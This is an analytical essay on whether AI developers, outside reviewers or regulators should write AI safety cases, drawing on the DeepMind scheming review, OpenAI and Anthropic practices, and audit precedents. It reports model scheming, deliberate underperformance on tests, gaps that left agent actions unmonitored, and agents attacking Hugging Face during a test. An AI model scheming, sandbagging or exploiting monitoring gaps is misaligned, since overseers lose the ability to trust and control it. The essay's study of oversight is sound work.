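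Buhl and colleagues leave the writing to the developer partly to use its expertise and resources, and partly because AI changes so quickly. A fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, whereas a developer that makes its own argument can choose methods that suit its model. Wakeham similarly argued that oil platforms differed too much for one rulebook.

They are less definite about the reviewer. Their summary describes an independent third party, such as an auditor, but they also allow an internal reviewer and sketch a process in which one team at the company writes the case and another looks for faults. A regulator could both review the case and decide on it. Outsiders can also contribute before the review, as the experts and red-teamers do in the paper's example, so the developer could write a case that rests largely on their evidence.

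Buhl and colleagues accept that companies and regulators do not yet have the capacity to review such cases well. They also mention critics who think safety cases give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. The few published reviews of AI safety cases are therefore worth examining closely.

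### DeepMind's argument about scheming

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outside team reviewed the case and what the team found.

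DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in) as well as the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind cited published work and its own threat modelling to show that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm. It then used tests whose tasks stand in for the real abilities to show that Gemini lacked at least one. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a reviewer can challenge it by finding a route to severe harm that doesn't need both abilities, or by showing that the tests are weaker evidence than DeepMind thinks.

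By arguing from inability, DeepMind avoids having to prove that the model's aims are good, which is harder. The reviewers praised the case for setting out its argument, and some of the ways it could fail, more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. DeepMind also released the tests.

### Four person-months of review

The six reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Between them they knew about safety engineering, machine learning, AI governance and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end. Otherwise they worked from published documents.

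The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. When they reported that the method worked well, they were therefore partly judging a colleague's work. However, readers can check most of the faults the reviewers found against DeepMind's paper without accepting the method.

Each reviewer read the safety case alone and noted concerns before the team discussed it. The team then formed its own understanding of the system and how it might cause harm, checked the logic of each step, weighed the evidence and looked for counter-examples. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Leveson recommends this approach to counter the bias of an author arguing for safety.

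They found that a reader could not tell what several parts of the case meant:

| What the reviewers wanted to know | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which decision the case supported | They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as research |
| What "severe harm" meant | The case did not define it, so the reviewers chose their own definition |
| What system the claim covered | It might have been the bare model, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards |
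| Where people would use the system | "Internal deployment", without details of the teams, their purposes or the oversight |
| When the case would stop being valid | It did not explain what behaviour would invalidate it |
| Which hazards DeepMind had analysed | DeepMind had not published a hazard analysis |

"Internal deployment" could mean use by a few researchers at DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. A fault that causes little trouble in a research group could affect a large part of the world through those products.

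When a safety case expires also matters. If a model stays below an alert threshold in DeepMind's regular tests, the company assumes that models it develops before the next tests will stay below it too. Meanwhile, it is trying to improve some of the abilities that the model must lack for the safety case to hold, because they make its products more useful. An oil company does not usually try to make its gas more explosive, so an AI developer has a stronger reason to state when its safety case expires.

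### Testing the argument

The reviewers' most direct objection was to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth, and they gave two counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither required stealth, because the change went through a trusted route and the ordinary controls failed.

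Knight Capital is a weak example by the reviewers' own standard. They defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident, and the firm lost less than $500 million. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were also both accidents, so DeepMind could reply that ordinary oversight would still catch someone who meant harm. But CrowdStrike does show that one person's ordinary access can be enough to cause severe harm, so DeepMind would need evidence that its controls catch deliberate harm better than they catch honest mistakes.

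DeepMind had offered little such evidence. It claimed that people under its normal oversight cannot cause severe harm and labelled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short paragraph comparing AI models with human employees. They objected that AI systems act faster than employees, work at a larger scale and can all make the same mistake at once. The people overseeing them also get tired and come to trust automated systems too much.

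The reviewers judged the tests by asking whether the results were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. In an invented example, a model without the dangerous ability might fail a test 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it only 5 per cent. A failure would then be 19 times as likely from the model without the ability, which is strong evidence that the tested model lacks it. But if the test resembled real work so poorly that even a capable model failed 60 per cent of the time, a failure would be only about 1.6 times as likely from the model without the ability.

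The reviewers thought numbers would be too subjective to report in the main text, so they used words. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The two reviewers who did this rating exercise found it a useful discipline, but said the ratings were not directly useful.

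The reviewers' broadest criticism was that DeepMind relied only on evidence about the product. In aviation and nuclear power, a company must also provide evidence about how the company operates: who checks changes, how staff report problems and whether managers respond. Occidental's permit system would have looked adequate on paper to anyone who did not ask whether the night shift used it. The reviewers thought no test of a model's behaviour could replace this kind of evidence when the possible harm is so great.

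### Gaps that only the developer could fill

Six outsiders, working part-time and mostly from public documents, found serious gaps in a leading AI developer's safety case. This is good evidence that outside review is worthwhile even when reviewers have little access. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field, so a review of another developer's safety case would probably find similar ones.

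The DeepMind example is weaker evidence that outsiders should write the safety case. Only DeepMind could have said which decision the case supported, which teams would use the model and what tools the model would have. The reviewers spent part of their time constructing a system description and a hazard analysis because DeepMind had not supplied them. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. HSE did something similar when it sent issue notes to offshore companies, but it could also refuse to accept a safety case if the answers were poor.

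Their recommendations would make a second attempt easier. Developers should state the purpose of the case, define the system and its setting, and say which parts of the argument they consider weakest. If they withhold evidence for security or commercial reasons, they should say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Reviewers should assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't simply adopt its assumptions.

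The reviewers also recommend that organisations write and take responsibility for their own safety cases, in a culture that doesn't punish people for raising problems. They state this briefly without arguing for it, and they had no case by an outside author to compare with DeepMind's. Still, they had just spent three months looking for faults in a developer's work, and they acknowledged at the outset that a developer writing its own case faces confirmation bias and conflicting incentives.

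The review was published in April 2026, ten months after DeepMind's June 2025 description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its findings could affect only later models. The reviewers do not report that DeepMind changed its conclusion. They acknowledge that a developer under commercial pressure would want a quicker review, but leave open whether one is possible.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic started with safety cases and has moved towards risk reports. Its 2024 sketches of safety case arguments showed how such a case might be structured, and it warned that a full one could easily be hundreds of pages long. It wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

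By 2025 Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case", according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong. The company would identify the most immediate risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind's policy also sent its response plans to internal councils for approval. At both companies, therefore, the developer or bodies it had set up made the final decision.

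In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* around published "Risk Reports". A risk report is closer to what Greenblatt wanted, because its writers do not have to start from the conclusion that the model is safe. But Anthropic's staff still write the reports about Anthropic's own models, so the financial conflict of interest remains.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed at least two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's interests. It reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In the pilot, Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed but criticised parts of the reasoning.

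Barrett and colleagues say their limited engagement with the developer distinguishes their review from METR's. METR, which had closer contact, agreed with the company, while Barrett and colleagues, who had almost none, found the argument inadequate. Two reviews, of different models and different arguments, are too few to show why the conclusions differed. Closer contact may have resolved doubts that public documents leave open, or it may have led METR to see the question as Anthropic did. A published record of what METR believed before it read Anthropic's argument would help readers distinguish between these explanations.

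### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI later applied the idea to an earlier stage of a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

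The guidelines cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop a run automatically after a serious alert. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover how staff or customers later use the model.

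Starting this early addresses part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases begin at release. An AI agent can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, so a safety case that began at the agents' public release would have come too late.

By November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. It now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It says these requirements have slowed its releases, and that it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

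OpenAI writes these cases itself. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The November post is vaguer and says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for any particular model, so outsiders cannot examine one the way the six reviewers examined DeepMind's.

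The board committee is the part of this arrangement furthest from the people who build the models, and it has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony as encouraging but notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee intervened. The campaign also sees warning signs that the non-profit parent may not be overseeing the company independently enough.

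Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He said that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. By that standard, his presence on the committee should reassure people only if outsiders can see what the committee does.

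David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, and he published an essay about it on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames a culture of moving from launch to launch with too little room for care, and doubts that more rules would be enough to fix it. This is one man's account, and OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its practices. But if he is right, a careful author inside the company can write an accurate report and still not slow the launch it describes.

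### Evaluators inside the company

For several years OpenAI has brought in outsiders to test its models. OpenAI says some of them could read a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that others reviewed the company's methods. In 2026 the companies started promising to go further and let evaluators work inside the developer for months at a time.

METR and Redwood Research tried this kind of outside check at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's premises, using its devices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several faults, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected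 its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

Two people found these faults in three weeks. The DeepMind reviewers could not have found similar faults in three months, because DeepMind had not described its oversight in its paper. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive details.

On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

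OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall well short of Altman's promise.

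The outside reviews so far have differed greatly in what the reviewers could see and publish:

| Reviewers | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind reviewers | Published documents | Their own paper, after giving DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft |
| METR and Redwood pilot | OpenAI's internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, without being free to disclose what OpenAI redacted |
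| Apollo, November agreement | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, which can explain how any redactions affect the conclusions |
| METR, November agreement | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce, November agreement | Selected models, alignment tests, safety case documentation and researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
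| Goodfire, November agreement | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the most useful to a sceptical reader. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee and cannot establish independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can count that against OpenAI, as the sceptical regulator did with the missing valve certificate. Readers of the pilot summary could not do this because they could not tell what was missing.

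Good publication terms do not make up for limits on what the evaluators can examine. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment covers one training run, within which it can set its own priorities. Transluce will be at OpenAI for six weeks. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. Transluce comes closest to reviewing a safety case because it has access to safety case documentation, but its task is to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.

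Access to employees is the most contested term. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read the Slack messages that staff send each other. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

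OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and AI developers worry that evaluators could pass them to rivals. But a list of approved interviewees lets a developer choose whom evaluators hear from. If a reviewer of the Nimrod safety case had met only people BAE Systems chose, the reviewer might never have spoken to a flight engineer, and so might have missed the mistake about the hot duct. OpenAI could let evaluators interview anyone and protect its secrets by binding them to confidentiality.

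### The dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified.

The researchers have since accused OpenAI of retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already publicly committed to employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

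These accounts mostly address different questions. OpenAI gave a reason for dismissing three people, and the three describe what happened to the evaluators' access. The company could have had good grounds for the dismissals and still be breaking its promise. The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals were fair. The published terms support the researchers' account of access, since employees do not normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

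Whether or not they were justified, the dismissals could also affect future reviews. Mowshowitz expects them to make other employees more cautious with outsiders. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information may not mention an embarrassing test result, even to an approved evaluator. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing exactly what its staff may tell evaluators and by protecting staff who follow those rules.

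### What the law makes developers write

The law also leaves most of the writing to developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties from developers that break their own frameworks. Cullen would have recognised this as self-regulation backed by sanctions. The Act makes developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

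Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories write their own safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They must generally also have independent evaluators assess each of these models, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

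OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's and the EU's requirements. Its topics include risk assessment, incident response and the use of outside experts. Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to accept what the developer wrote before a release, so a developer that submits a weak argument can still go ahead, while an offshore operator could not.

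The authorities can still act after a system causes damage. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety. A lawsuit could make developers more careful, but it comes too late to improve the safety case for the system that caused the damage.

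Congress has considered making outside checks compulsory. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that the proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and that OpenAI supports it. In September, senators were also drafting a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce put new models through safety checks before release. Either proposal could leave developers writing their own safety cases but unable to refuse an outside check.

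Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal. They suggested that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open who would enforce this and what part governments might play. The two men would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculates them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. If the duty to show a safety case depends on such a score, evaluators will need to check the measurement as well as the argument. Otherwise, a developer could put off writing the case by reporting a model as less capable than it is.

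## Safety cases written by a third party or a regulator

When a developer measures its own model and writes its own safety case, outsiders have to find any mistakes. An outsider could write the case instead. Companies already hire consultants to draft safety cases, but those consultants usually want the company's next contract. An independent author would need access to the system, the skill to understand it, and pay that does not depend on the conclusion.

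A third party or regulator needs more access to write a safety case than to review one. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case could report that the document did not say which staff would use the model, but an author would have had to find out. Few people have the skills to write a safety case, and some of them come from the companies they would be writing about. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may still own shares in a former employer, or may later take a job at a company they have assessed.

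A consultancy's pay can depend on its conclusion even if nobody offers a bribe, because one that finds a platform unsafe may not be hired again. There is good experimental evidence on the effects of changing this incentive, though it concerns pollution, not safety cases.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The pollution control board of Gujarat, an Indian state, regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. Its inspections seemed not to be working, so in 1996 the state's High Court required plants likely to pollute heavily to also submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

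*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict. Each audit team needed qualified staff and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for false reports. In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while taking and analysing the samples cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The board thought the reports were useless and hardly read them.

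The researchers and the board took 473 plants in and around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. They changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
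- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it.

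| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Readings that the engineers placed there | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

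Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules, so the improvement cannot be entirely due to better auditors joining the new scheme. The firms could already measure pollution, and they started reporting it when their next job no longer depended on the plant.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They risked the board's harshest penalties, which it reserved for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. However, the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, and a few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of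 the average difference.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. But everyone under the new rules got the bonus at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software so that neither the plants nor its own officials can choose the auditor. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed fee for the audit. The polluter can therefore still pay for the audit, as long as it cannot choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

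The old rules are as instructive for safety cases as the new ones. Under the old rules, the auditors were certified third parties with formal duties, and they still invented readings. Having an outside firm write a safety case would achieve little if the company could replace that firm the following year.

The new rules would be harder to copy for safety cases. The engineers could catch a false reading by sampling the same chimney a few days later, and someone could also rerun an outside author's tests of a valve or an AI model. But nobody can check an estimate that a model has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, so nobody could pay the author a bonus for getting it right. The Gujarat auditors also only had to report measurements, while the author of a safety case has to judge which dangers matter, and random assignment would not improve that judgement.

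### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) make judgements of this kind. An agency studies a bond and publishes its own opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower, or issuer, supplies much of the information but does not write the opinion. Since the 1970s the issuer has also paid the agency for it.

In 1974, S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers, as Moody's had already done. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them after the switch. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a greater conflict of interest, either because it expected higher fees or because the bond was riskier. If S&P had become more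 optimistic about the economy, its other ratings should have risen too.

Higher ratings could still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps a paying issuer is more willing to explain its finances. If so, the same commercial relationship can give an author both better information and a reason to be lenient. A developer might similarly tell a trusted contractor things it would hide from an assessor it had not chosen. An independent author would therefore need a legal right to the developer's information, because the developer might not share it voluntarily.

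Outside judgements can fail badly, as credit ratings did in the American mortgage market before 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2010 staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* explains that most American subprime mortgages had ended up in securities, most of which the credit rating agencies rated investment grade. From July 2007, Moody's and S&P cut the vast majority of their top AAA ratings on mortgage securities to junk, according to the US Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

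Fees cannot be the whole explanation, since issuers had already been paying them for more than 30 years. The securities were also new and complicated, so the agencies could have made honest mistakes. But Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex mortgage securities more accurately than the team that handled new business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had people who could see the problem, but a different team made the initial ratings.

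AI models are also new and complicated. There are few large developers, so an assessor that lost one as a client could lose much of its income.

### Who pays AI evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI depend on developers even when developers do not fund them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that developers took part in outside evaluations voluntarily, usually under confidential, ad hoc contracts. Evaluators relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

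Koivula and Tlaie call this funding "brittle". Many evaluators are small organisations that could not afford to lose a client, and the donations that make up the shortfall are unpredictable. METR has said that it is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. This protects METR's income, but a developer that dislikes a report can still give it less access next time. By contrast, a Gujarat plant that submits no audit risks losing its electricity.

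Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. They calculate that if each company contributed 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would each pay between $10 million and $50 million. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period. Companies would no longer choose or pay their own assessors, which matches two of the four changes made in Gujarat. The proposal has no equivalent of the engineers' repeat readings. The companies would also remain the main contributors, and if contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to leave together.

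Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would give developers more choice by having the government authorise several private bodies to certify them. These bodies would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. A developer that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects competition to reveal which approach works best, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards would need to be strong, because auditors in Gujarat competed by offering cheap and favourable reports.

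### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues work out in detail what access an outsider would need. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
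| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, including safety cases; samples of training records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model, system and decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and sites visited at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

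They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest level. They thought the third level might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Much of their argument for deep access is based on what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the company as a whole. An auditor might examine the public chatbot and never see an internal version with more permissions. A filter might change a week after the audit, or two safe components might become dangerous in combination. The author of a safety case could make the same mistakes, and would need something close to the third level of access to avoid most of them. An outsider with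 only the first level would have to copy much of the safety case from the developer's statements.

AI companies could probably afford to pay an outside author. Koivula and Tlaie put the capital spending of the top companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each, so even several million dollars a year would be a small expense. The right to examine everything, and enough people able to use that right, would be much harder to get than the money.

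From the third level upwards, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditors. Below that, they rely on disclosure, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much an auditor earns from one client. They also want alternatives to company payment explored urgently. The Gujarat evidence suggests requiring independent payment from the lowest level. Auditors there spent about three days a year at each plant, yet choosing and paying them independently seems to have made a large difference.

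Many of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI or plan to, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they could benefit from demand for audits. They do not ask to write the safety case, however. At the second and third levels, the company supplies it and the auditors verify it. The paper suggests future research on an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine evidence from the whole company, but does not say who should write it.

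### An outsider's report on an accident

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Outsiders with access to a company's records can evidently write a useful account of what went wrong.

Unlike a safety case, METR's accident report only had to explain a past event. METR did not have to argue that OpenAI could safely run the same agents again, state the conditions under which it would be safe, or keep the document accurate as the agents changed, and OpenAI could agree with the whole report without promising anything.

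An outside author could write a similar account for a safety case, covering incidents, test results and faults in monitoring. But OpenAI would still have to decide which tools its agents could use next month and who would monitor the agents. If METR wrote that part, it would have to either guess what OpenAI intended or tell OpenAI how to run its business, which a regulator has the authority to do but METR does not.

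### Environmental impact statements

For more than 50 years, the United States has required government agencies to write about the dangers of projects that others design and run. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, a federal agency must produce a "detailed statement" before it takes a major action that significantly affects the environment. Licensing a private dam or a state power line can count as such an action.

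The Federal Power Commission, which licensed power projects, tried to leave the writing of environmental statements to applicants. The Power Authority of the State of New York wanted to run a high-voltage line about 35 miles long through the Durham Valley. The Commission had the Authority write the environmental statement, checked its form and sent it to other agencies for comment. It planned to write its own statement only after the hearings, with its final decision. A county planning board, a town and a residents' association sued.

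In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the Second Circuit held that the Commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by using the applicant's statement in place of its own. The judges thought an applicant would probably rely on "self-serving assumptions", and noted that this applicant's statement began by denying that the power line would do any significant harm.

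The Commission replied that it had not left the applicant and the opponents to develop the record, because its staff had done field research and given written testimony. The judges did not think that testimony could replace a single, comprehensive analysis that others could examine during the review. They said local opponents might not be able to supply one either, because such groups generally have little money and technical expertise. The judges ordered the Commission's staff to write a statement before the hearing examiner's initial decision, early enough for opponents to question witnesses about it. They feared that otherwise the applicant's statement would make its preferred route the starting point and everyone would lose sight of the alternatives.

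The strongest argument for having a regulator write a safety case is that writing a separate analysis forces the regulator to ask whether the developer's document describes the right dangers. An inspector who starts with that document may spend months checking its claims and never ask that question.

The ruling did not remove the applicant's influence. The Environmental Law Reporter (ELR) comment *Delegation of the Drafting of Environmental Impact Statements* (1972) reports that the Commission kept resisting the order in other proceedings and that several agencies had similar rules. In the New York case, the Commission's staff carried out their own evaluation. According to a passage of the court's 1976 opinion quoted in Syfert, a legal citator, the staff relied on the Authority's computer studies and data from power companies, and the court did not find this unreasonable. ELR's *Greene County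 Planning Bd. v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1976) records that the court upheld the Commission's approval of the line. The staff's work may have improved the decision, but it took years.

Agencies also used contractors. Under regulations the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978, a contractor could write the environmental impact statement if the agency chose the firm, and the applicant commonly paid. The contractor had to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome, and the agency had to guide the work, evaluate it independently and take responsibility for the contents. Gujarat later adopted a similar system, but with random assignment and routine repeat measurements.

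In 2023 Congress partly reversed the rule on who may write an environmental impact statement. The Fiscal Responsibility Act requires agencies to set up procedures that let an applicant prepare the statement under the agency's supervision, but the agency must still evaluate it independently and take responsibility for it. The Act also generally limits statements to 150 pages and gives agencies two years to finish them, which suggests that Congress was mainly worried about delay.

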